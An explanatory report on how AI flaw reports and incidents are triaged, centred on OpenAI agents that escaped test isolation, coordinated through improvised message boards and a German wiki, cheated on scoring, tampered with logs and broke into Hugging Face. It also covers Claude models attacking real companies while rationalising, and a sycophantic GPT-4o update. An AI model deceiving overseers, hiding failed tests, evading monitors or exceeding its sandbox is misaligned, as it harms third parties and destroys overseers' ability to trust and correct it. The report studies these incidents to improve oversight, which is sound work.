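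| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |

Roughly, a *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker could use, an *incident* is an event that has already done harm, and a *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm without any attacker. The deleted log is a hazard, because it happened in a test and nobody provoked it. Five of the twelve systems accept hazards, but none of the five belongs to a company that could retrain the model. The researchers looked at these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and OpenAI has since opened another channel.

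Only three of the twelve allow anonymous reports. Anonymity protects people who might face retaliation, but it also prevents the developer from asking them questions. That can lose information, since the nurses in the SAFE Loop pilot revealed far more in interviews than on forms. A longer form doesn't always collect more kinds of information. MITRE's 53 fields cover 19 kinds, while the OECD framework's 29 fields cover 21.

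When a form leaves out the model's version and how the user reached it, as most do, the engineer has to guess. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, their own software or other companies' products. Each route can involve different standing instructions and tools. If a report names only "Claude" and there are three versions, two modes and three routes to consider, the engineer has 18 possible setups to test. If the deleted-log failure occurs in only one of them, at its rate of three in 400, he may need 398 runs in each, or 7,164 in all, for a 95% chance of seeing it.

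Reproduction steps can be a problem even when a form asks for them. Longpre and colleagues define them as instructions for "reliably replicating the issue", which nobody could give for the deleted log. An outsider who leaves the field empty looks careless, but filling it in may lead the engineer to do a handful of runs in which the failure doesn't appear. Developers asked for a way to identify the session in which a failure occurred, so that they could look up their own record of the session if they had not yet deleted it.

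### Excluded before anyone rates them

Developers' scope rules can exclude an alignment failure without anyone considering its severity. When Google relaunched its reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, it ruled prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still encourages researchers to report these problems, but doesn't think a reward programme is the right place for them.

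Earlier criteria from Google (2023) also excluded issues the company already knew about. This avoids paying twice for the same bug, but someone has to decide whether two failures are the same. Google could reasonably say it already knows that agents delete the wrong files. If a triager treats the deleted log as another case of that issue and excludes the report as a duplicate, Google loses the new part of the finding, that the agent may be hiding a failed test.

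OpenAI's rules leave more room. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not security vulnerabilities. It covers several kinds of agent misbehaviour:

- an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent, in at least 50% of attempts
- an agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website, at scale
- an agent takes some other potentially harmful action, with "plausible and material harm"

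Other flaws may qualify case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek reports that the rules list the coding agent Codex among the products researchers should examine, so an outsider could try to submit the deleted log under the third heading. A hidden test failure could do material harm in a program that calculates drug doses, but probably not in a hobby project. OpenAI might therefore accept or reject a report of the same behaviour depending on what the agent was working on. The case-by-case route looks less promising, because a tendency that a model picked up in training may have no discrete fix.

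The 50% rule applies only to hijacking, but it excludes some serious attacks. An attack that works 10% of the time doesn't qualify, although an attacker who sent it to 1,000 agents would hijack about 100 of them. The rule does let triagers check a report quickly, because an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

Anthropic's public form accepted reports of vulnerabilities when Longpre and colleagues examined it in July 2025. The company had also started an invitation-only bounty in 2024 for flaws in its models' safeguards. Its form is one of the three that allow anonymous reports. Anonymity could help a customer's employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement, if the form accepts the kind of failure they want to report.

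A report can be useful even if it is out of scope for a reward, and the researcher can still send it through a feedback button or a content form. But different people read those, and they are probably looking for offensive or illegal answers. If the report doesn't reach anyone who uses the severity scale, improving the scale won't help.

### Why developers limit what they accept

The most obvious problem with outside reports is the number of bad ones. In October 2026 Google paused product vulnerability reports to its reward programme for open-source software after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Engineers can usually check reports of software bugs against the code. A programme that paid for reports of any worrying behaviour by a chatbot would be harder to run,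 because people can produce unlimited odd answers and the model may never repeat them.

Developers can also judge a report more easily if they have defined the failure beforehand. OpenAI runs a private programme that pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets past the model's safeguards on every question in a fixed set about biology. Researchers know what counts as success, and the company knows which team should respond. This approach can't work for a failure that nobody has thought of.

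Assessing an outside report also takes expertise. A bank's lawyer, a chemist and a Thai speaker may all find real failures that the same triager can't evaluate. Rejecting reports that triagers aren't qualified to assess saves time, but if the model is sold for those uses, some customers will have no one to report failures to.

### The DEF CON exercise

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas spent two days in August 2024 looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 flaw reports to a panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety organisation, and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

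A flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's documented purpose. The panel judged whether each problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. Panellists began with the quickest checks and read a report closely only if it passed them. They returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. The most common reason was that the report showed only one example of a known kind of failure, when the panel wanted evidence of a systematic problem.

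One participant, a security engineer, kept submitting single prompts that got harmful answers. In ordinary security work one successful break-in is enough, but the panel wanted to know how the model usually behaves. In response to such submissions, the panel offered $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then found they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, and at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks.

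Both refusals frustrated the engineer, but after several conversations with the panel he learned to demonstrate broader failures. He won two $500 awards, a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work and another $350, apparently from seven small awards. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small payments. If they are right, flatly refusing weak reports can drive away someone who is about to produce a strong one.

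Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The model's documentation could be read as supporting that use, so the panel accepted the flaw and changed the documentation to rule it out. McGregor and colleagues say this makes responsible users substantially less likely to repeat cases in which lawyers gave courts citations invented by a chatbot. That seems optimistic, since the model would still give the same legal advice and the change only helps people who read the documentation.

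The exercise also uncovered a failure that lay outside the model participants were testing and that its developers had not planned for. OLMo ran with a filter called WildGuard, which was supposed to block harmful requests. When the filter detected a problem, the organisers' setup sent the request to OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, but OLMo could still answer. Participants couldn't see this setup, and many of their reports reflected it directly or indirectly. An outsider may therefore have good evidence of a failure and still attribute it to the wrong part of the system.

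The organisers recorded every prompt and answer, which let the panel check whether a participant had reported only the failures. Some arguments did not match the data. Most developers have similar records of how people use their services, so they could check an outsider's count in the same way if the report identified the sessions.

McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers reward reports of systematic failures but keep some way to recognise single examples. They suggest filtering reports by the sender's past success, which would reduce the panel's workload but could count against people who look for rare failures. They also suggest a template, a public list of successful reports and a tool for labelling answers as safe or unsafe. They don't say how many reports were accepted, so readers can't tell how many real flaws the panel turned away. Much of the exercise depended on conversation.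 The organisers ran what amounted to a help desk, with volunteers who argued the participants' side, and they doubt that the event would have worked without it.

Under the panel's standard, a single transcript showing the deleted log would probably have been returned to its author. The evaluator also noticed that the agent deletes logs only when tests fail, and that pattern is much closer to a systematic flaw. She would have needed someone to tell her which of the two to send.

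### One report for every developer

In 2025 Longpre and a group that included several people from the DEF CON exercise proposed three changes: a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes that are broad in scope and legally protect researchers who act in good faith, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected. Language models often share weaknesses, so a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors.

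FLARE-AI is the group's attempt to build part of this. Reporters first answer whether the flaw has already done harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to send as evidence. Their answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The system then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

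In the consultation, researchers who find flaws wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act. A single form can only partly resolve this conflict. To accommodate both groups, FLARE-AI makes most questions optional and accepts "unknown" as an answer. Academics also pointed out that reporters can't be expected to know whether training data or a system prompt caused a failure. Asking them to guess could send the report to the wrong team, though a guess marked as such might still be a useful lead.

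Sending a report to twelve developers makes it more likely that at least one will accept it. Even if each wrongly rejected 80% of real findings, all twelve would reject the same one only 7% of the time, provided they decided independently. In practice their decisions would probably be correlated, because several of them exclude the same kinds of failure. Twelve triagers would also have to read the same report, at a time when companies are already closing their inboxes.

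Security researchers warned the group that reports of slight variations on one flaw could flood the system, and suggested grouping reports with similar meanings. Grouping would save work on jailbreaks, but a report of a deleted log might be grouped with a hundred complaints about lost files. A safer system would group the reports for reading but keep the evidence from each one.

When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, and Zhu and colleagues described it as a demo. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports, faster triage or more repairs. Its main immediate benefit may be that it accepts reports of hazards, although a developer can still decide that a reported hazard is out of scope.

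### METR's incident collection

METR has approached the problem from the other end, by asking developers for their own findings. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, drew on internal models and confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the sources of the 44 cases it collected:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models the companies shared | 18 |
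| Anthropic's system cards (reports published with new models) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies, anonymously | 2 |

These numbers can't be used to compare the companies. Anthropic accounts for seven times as many public cases as OpenAI, but that could just mean it publishes more. Only two incidents came from confidential sharing. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

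METR also had to do its own triage of more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated on its tests. It picked the cases that seemed most interesting after a quick review, so a different reviewer might have picked others. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes its list a better guide to what agents do unprompted.

The list ranks incidents by how far an agent exceeded its task and how hard it tried to hide what it did. The tiers depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, so an incident can rank highly even if it harmed no one, which is not the case on most hospital scales. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

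None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But a case in which an agent had erased the evidence would be unlikely to make the list. METR and Redwood Research later found that agents at OpenAI did try to tamper with logs that July. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* advises investigators to check whether an agent could write to its own record and warns against treating an agent's explanation of itself as testimony.

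On July 28, 2026, METR set out how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. As The Decoder summarises the proposal, companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. The investigators would try to establish:

- which models and safeguards were involved, and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident
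- whether it deceived people or worked with other agents, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances
- which training runs, if any, had rewarded the behaviour
- whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it also suggests shorter ones that could establish the basic facts.

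This would preserve far more of a finding's evidence and meaning than any form could, but it would be too expensive for most findings. Someone would also first have to recognise which incidents were the most serious. If the company recorded the deleted log as "file handling", no investigator would ask to see it. Recording every incident helps only if outsiders can search the records themselves or read a random sample of the minor cases.

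Companies can also refuse to let outsiders investigate. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face break-in did so with OpenAI's consent. They say no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise for such an investigation, and they want a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify.

### When the law requires a report

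Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some incidents to the authorities, but none of these laws covers every alarming action by a model.

| Law | Who must report | Main events covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
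| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large developers of such models | "Critical safety incidents", largely following California's definition | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |

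Under Article 73, a harmless action doesn't count as a serious incident, because the AI system must have led to one of the listed harms. The system must also belong to a high-risk category, such as software used in hiring or medical devices. An ordinary coding agent usually doesn't, so deleting the log meets neither requirement.

California's rule on deception is the exception, because it doesn't require harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The rule excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it.

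The evaluator was testing whether the agent could fix a bug, so that exclusion probably wouldn't apply to the deleted log. Although the agent arguably deceived its developer by hiding a failed test, three deleted logs in a small program would hardly demonstrate an increased risk of mass casualties, so the company would almost certainly not have to report them. The case for having to report would be much stronger if an agent disabled the company's monitoring to copy itself to an outside server, even if staff stopped it before it did any damage.

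A high threshold for reporting is defensible. If companies had to report every deceptive answer, officials would get more reports than they could handle, as software maintainers already do. But California's threshold depends on whether the agent was deceptive and what its behaviour implies about future risk. Raters are likely to disagree about both, and a company that records a case as confusion would not have to report it as deception.

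The deadlines don't fully protect against slow handoffs either. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU's from when the provider becomes aware of it. The deleted-log form took 11 days to reach a training engineer. If he had been the first to realise that a finding was reportable, the company might count the days from that moment, while a regulator might count them from the evaluator's first transcript.

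Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate after reporting an incident. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This protects evidence that a hurried repair might destroy, but only for incidents that somebody has already recognised as serious.

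## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well an agent can find and use security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

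OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour since late May. On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report that lists when staff saw it and some of the decisions that followed. Outsiders can use the report to trace what one group at the company knew that the next did not.

### From the first sighting to the restart

| Date | What staff saw | How they treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Not published |
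| June 27 | Agents scanning the research network, traced to an ExploitGym run that used the board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5–6 | An outage, then signs that someone had taken control of one service | Security staff repaired the service, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
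| July 19–20 | Unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Responders stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face |

The message board began with tasks that agents could not complete. OpenAI ran a service called Artifactory, which supplied agents with software packages. On May 12, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Other agents soon found such notes and began writing their own. By May 26 agents had also reached the internet through the service, and around then an internal team saw some of this activity.

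OpenAI has not identified the team or disclosed what the team recorded and whom it told, so the finding may never have reached triage. The team saw one agent using the board, which may have looked odd rather than dangerous. As with the deleted log, only someone who compared many runs could see the more worrying pattern.

The responders on June 27 understood much more. They worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The finding was backed by evidence and described fairly accurately, but it lost its urgency when on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and they kept control of it until their heavy traffic knocked the service out on July 4. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the responders knew about the administrator access.

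On July 5 responders found an unauthorised user and other changes in Artifactory. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. That day and the next, OpenAI closed the known route to administrator access, rebuilt the service and told Artifactory's maker about the flaw. This was a quick and sensible response to the compromise of one service, but OpenAI says the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

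The rebuild happened to erase the board. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had built a new board using a method the repair had not blocked.

The repair had changed the service but not the model. The agents that rebuilt the board had trained while the first board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. The company thinks training had reinforced the habit, making the agents more likely to think of a message board. If so, patching Artifactory could not remove the habit, just as blocking deletions would not stop the log-deleting agent from misreporting its tests. Knowing about the board on July 5 would have given leaders a reason to ask what the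 model had learned before they restarted the evaluations.

### Matching two investigations

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it did so as a possible victim. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine in OpenAI's own infrastructure, but nothing yet linked the activity to Hugging Face.

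The companies found the connection by comparing details. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Two reports that mentioned only "a security incident" would not have revealed the match. The companies might have found it on July 17, depending on what Hugging Face knew by then and what it told a customer. OpenAI's account doesn't cover either point.

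### Why the signals stayed apart

OpenAI's account shows that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board, but not why. Several explanations are consistent with it.

The information may have stayed within the groups that found it, which would be a case of Vaughan's structural secrecy. But OpenAI has not said whether anyone who investigated the June 27 alert also worked on the outage eight days later. If someone did, the response team already had the information, and the failure was that nobody thought it worth raising.

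The available categories probably contributed. OpenAI acknowledges that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual safety or security categories, and that recognising these behaviours may take several kinds of specialist. A security team is familiar with network scans, outages and unauthorised accounts and has a standard repair for each, but not with a note from one agent asking others for a file. ExploitGym may also have made the warning signs look normal, because an agent probing a network during a hacking test can easily seem to be doing its assigned task.

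Staff may have dismissed the board because they had seen similar behaviour too often to find it alarming, rather than because it was new. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, the US senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes an employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". But coordination between supposedly isolated agents called for a different response than a single agent breaking a rule would.

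Another explanation, which has little to do with lost information, is that a warning reached people with the authority to act on it and they put the schedule first. The New York Times reported on September 29 that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the report's opening. The emails concerned monitoring, so they don't show that executives knew about the board. But by this account, a better triage form would not have changed the executives' decision.

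In its summary of findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors it used on most of its internal coding work and many training runs were not running on the evaluations in this incident.

### The German wiki

In September, outside researchers found that agents had also used a public German wiki for programmers as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents traded tips on cheating and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent pointed the others to a backup page.

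Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that staff had found out and intervened. If that happened in June, as Blumenthal's letter suggests, people at OpenAI knew about a second message board before the July outage. But the evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI did not say when it learned of the wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

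In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained that it had not disclosed the case because it considered the wiki incident "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". A triager would use the same reasoning to close a report as a duplicate. The description is accurate, since the earlier disclosures included agents using the internet in unintended ways, but it is too broad to show that many agents were coordinating on somebody else's website. That detail would have connected the wiki to the board inside OpenAI.

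### What METR and Redwood could examine

METR and Redwood's investigation established a great deal about what the agents did, but it did not cover the decisions of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The investigation also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation process. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings, but it does not say whether those findings included who knew about the board. The public timeline of warnings therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account.

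OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the investigators, then invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. This was far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, they found that agents had disguised small parts of what they did. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if they concern different records, but an investigator who relies on transcripts would want to know which ones are safe from tampering.

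OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR says the company made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. It adds in a footnote that the investigators knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR need to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access.

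That access depends partly on individual employees. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. The three fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and they say colleagues are now afraid to speak up. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who think reporting is risky will pass on fewer findings.

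### How much of this is hindsight

OpenAI worded its main admission differently in two documents published on the same day. In its summary, it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the full technical report it wrote "could". "Should" is the stronger admission because it means that staff made the wrong decision with what they knew, not only that another decision was possible. OpenAI also listed weak escalation in the summary as a contributor to the incident. Neither document specifies which signals called for action or who should have acted.

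People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error called *hindsight bias*. As with the shuttle accidents, the sightings in May and June stand out because investigators searched backwards from a disaster. OpenAI has not published the number of similar alerts that were not followed by an incident. That number may be large, given that the company reported roughly 1,000 moderately severe cases in March. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it also saw unwanted behaviour from another internal model that its existing evaluations had missed, but this happened during limited, monitored use.

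Whether staff should stop an evaluation after an alert depends on how often such alerts lead to a break-in. Suppose a serious break-in does 50 times as much harm as stopping an evaluation, and stopping would prevent it. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 2%. Staff should stop every time if one alert in 20 leads to a break-in, but they can reasonably carry on if only one in 2,000 does.

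The same example shows what separate teams can lose. Suppose a break-in is developing in one evaluation out of every 1,000, and each warning sign is ten times as likely in that evaluation as in a harmless one. Someone who starts from one in 1,000 and sees independent signs should then reason as follows:

| Warning signs known | Chance that a break-in is developing | Stop at the 2% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
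| One | 1% | No |
| Two | 9% | Yes |
| Three | 50% | Yes |

A single team that had all three signs would be right to stop, even though three teams with one sign each would all be right to continue. The real signs involved the same service and some of the same behaviour, so together they would count for less than independent signs. Even so, the combined chance would only have to pass 2% for stopping to be right.

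The argument that the danger was clear only in hindsight is a better defence of the decisions in May and July than of the one on June 27. By June 27, responders had confirmed that agents were communicating and moving through a network they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI had switched off other safeguards for these tests because it assumed the isolation would hold. Once the isolation had failed, OpenAI had good reason to stop the tests even if no agent ever attacked anyone.

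Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, because other runs used the same service and the model had already trained with the board available. Anthropic and Meta have both since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These disclosures make OpenAI's failure look less like one company's carelessness, but they also suggest that developers should take such warning signs more seriously than a history of harmless alerts would lead them to.

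### New rules for escalation

OpenAI already had a written plan for safety incidents before the attack became public, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting and triaging critical ones. The company is now adding a protocol for misalignment, with four parts:

- a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity
- a route for reports from both monitors and employees
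- a clearer statement of which teams must take part
- named authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart

These changes address much of what went wrong. Unauthorised coordination between agents is now on the list, so a repeat of the May sighting should go further. Naming who can approve a restart should also mean someone has to ask what caused an outage before evaluations resume.

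The most important change may be that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so under this rule they would have had to pause the run. But the rule applies only after a person or monitor has rated the alert as severe. The list of behaviours, like the hospitals' lists of reportable events, will also help less with new kinds of failure.

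OpenAI also now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved the monitors' ability to spot this behaviour after learning what had happened, at least for its own reviews. People had already noticed the first board more than six weeks before the break-in, and responders had traced its use two weeks before the break-in. An obligation to act on what staff had already seen would have helped more than earlier detection.

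Responders also need a way to find earlier sightings. The incident-response plan doesn't mention a shared record that the July responders could have searched for "Artifactory" or "message board". OpenAI may be building one. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on September 16 with six reports from the previous six months, covers tracking and investigating cases as well as disclosing them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for raising safety issues inside the company.

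OpenAI could test these reforms with a drill. It could give one team a report like the one from May and have another handle an outage a few weeks later, without telling either team about the other's task. If the second team restarts the evaluations without finding the first team's report, the new process has the same gap as the old one.

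## Failures whose seriousness was recognised late

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack doesn't explain why the early sightings were not taken more seriously. In four other cases, the developer has explained at least part of how it underrated or missed a failure, and this happened at a different step each time.

| Case | First sign | Where it lost force | When the developer saw the problem |
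|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off | The decision to release it | Two days after the release was complete |
| Break-ins by Claude models during security tests | Models attacked real companies | The judgement of what caused the attacks | About a month after the first public report |
| Flawed training environments at Anthropic | Automated monitors flagged them correctly | Human review, and the queue for repairs | Not published |
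| False tip from a Claude model to the police | One transcript contained an invented witness statement | Before anyone had noticed it | 72 days after the model sent it |

### A model that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with users too readily. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

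OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update passed its checks, but the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm done by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a launch. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

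Experts also spent time talking to the model, in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. These remarks were OpenAI's only reason to hold back the update, since its other tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it, and later called this "the wrong call".

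The testers' warning reached people who could act on it. But "slightly off" describes neither what is wrong nor how much harm it could do, so the warning had lost most of its meaning by the time anyone weighed it against the user test.

The user test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because many users enjoy being agreed with. Suppose the testers' unease meant a 30% chance of a serious problem, and a model without one does well with users 80% of the time. If a sycophantic model does well 90% of the time, a good result should raise the chance of a problem slightly, to about 33%. If the problem were something users dislike, such as slow answers, the model might do well only 20% of the time, and a good result would cut the chance to about 10%.

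OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and the user test counted the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well on the test. OpenAI believes the changes in this update together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so a team that checked only its own change would have had no reason to object.

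The decision is defensible if testers often have vague doubts about models that turn out to be fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and in its account it doesn't say how often testers had doubts about the others. It has since promised to block releases based on qualitative evidence even when user tests look good, and to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch. Testers could make their doubts easier to act on by attaching a few conversations and saying what bothered them in each.

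### Taking the model's word for it

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed break-ins in which Claude models attacked real companies during hacking exercises meant to target fictional ones. The models were wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to a "harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. The models had mostly described their targets as part of a simulation, which Anthropic considered an arguably reasonable belief.

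The same report contained evidence to the contrary. In all four runs that attacked one of the companies, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was not real. Anthropic had shared this evidence, but with an explanation that made it sound less alarming.

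On August 31, Anthropic added two alignment problems to its explanation. Its full assessment, published on September 9, calls them *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a task. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

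To check how Mythos 5 had interpreted its surroundings, the investigators took the outputs it had received from the systems it contacted and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise a real system when it saw the output without the preceding history.

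The investigators then edited the transcript to make the internet look more real, and let the model continue from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as before. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

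When the investigators added a blunter message stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. This is evidence against the idea that the model would act the same way whether or not its targets were real.

None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, though 27% of its replies acknowledged possible harm when the prompt described the answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. AI graders did much of the classification, and people could not check all of it.

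Both explanations can be true. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been sealed off from the internet as intended. But if a triage form allows only one category, that category determines which team gets the finding. A finding filed as an "operational failure" goes to the people who configure test machines, who can close the network connection but can't change how the model reasons when some other barrier fails. After the reassessment, Anthropic added tests of the model's reasoning, including a faulty exercise that nobody can solve within its rules.

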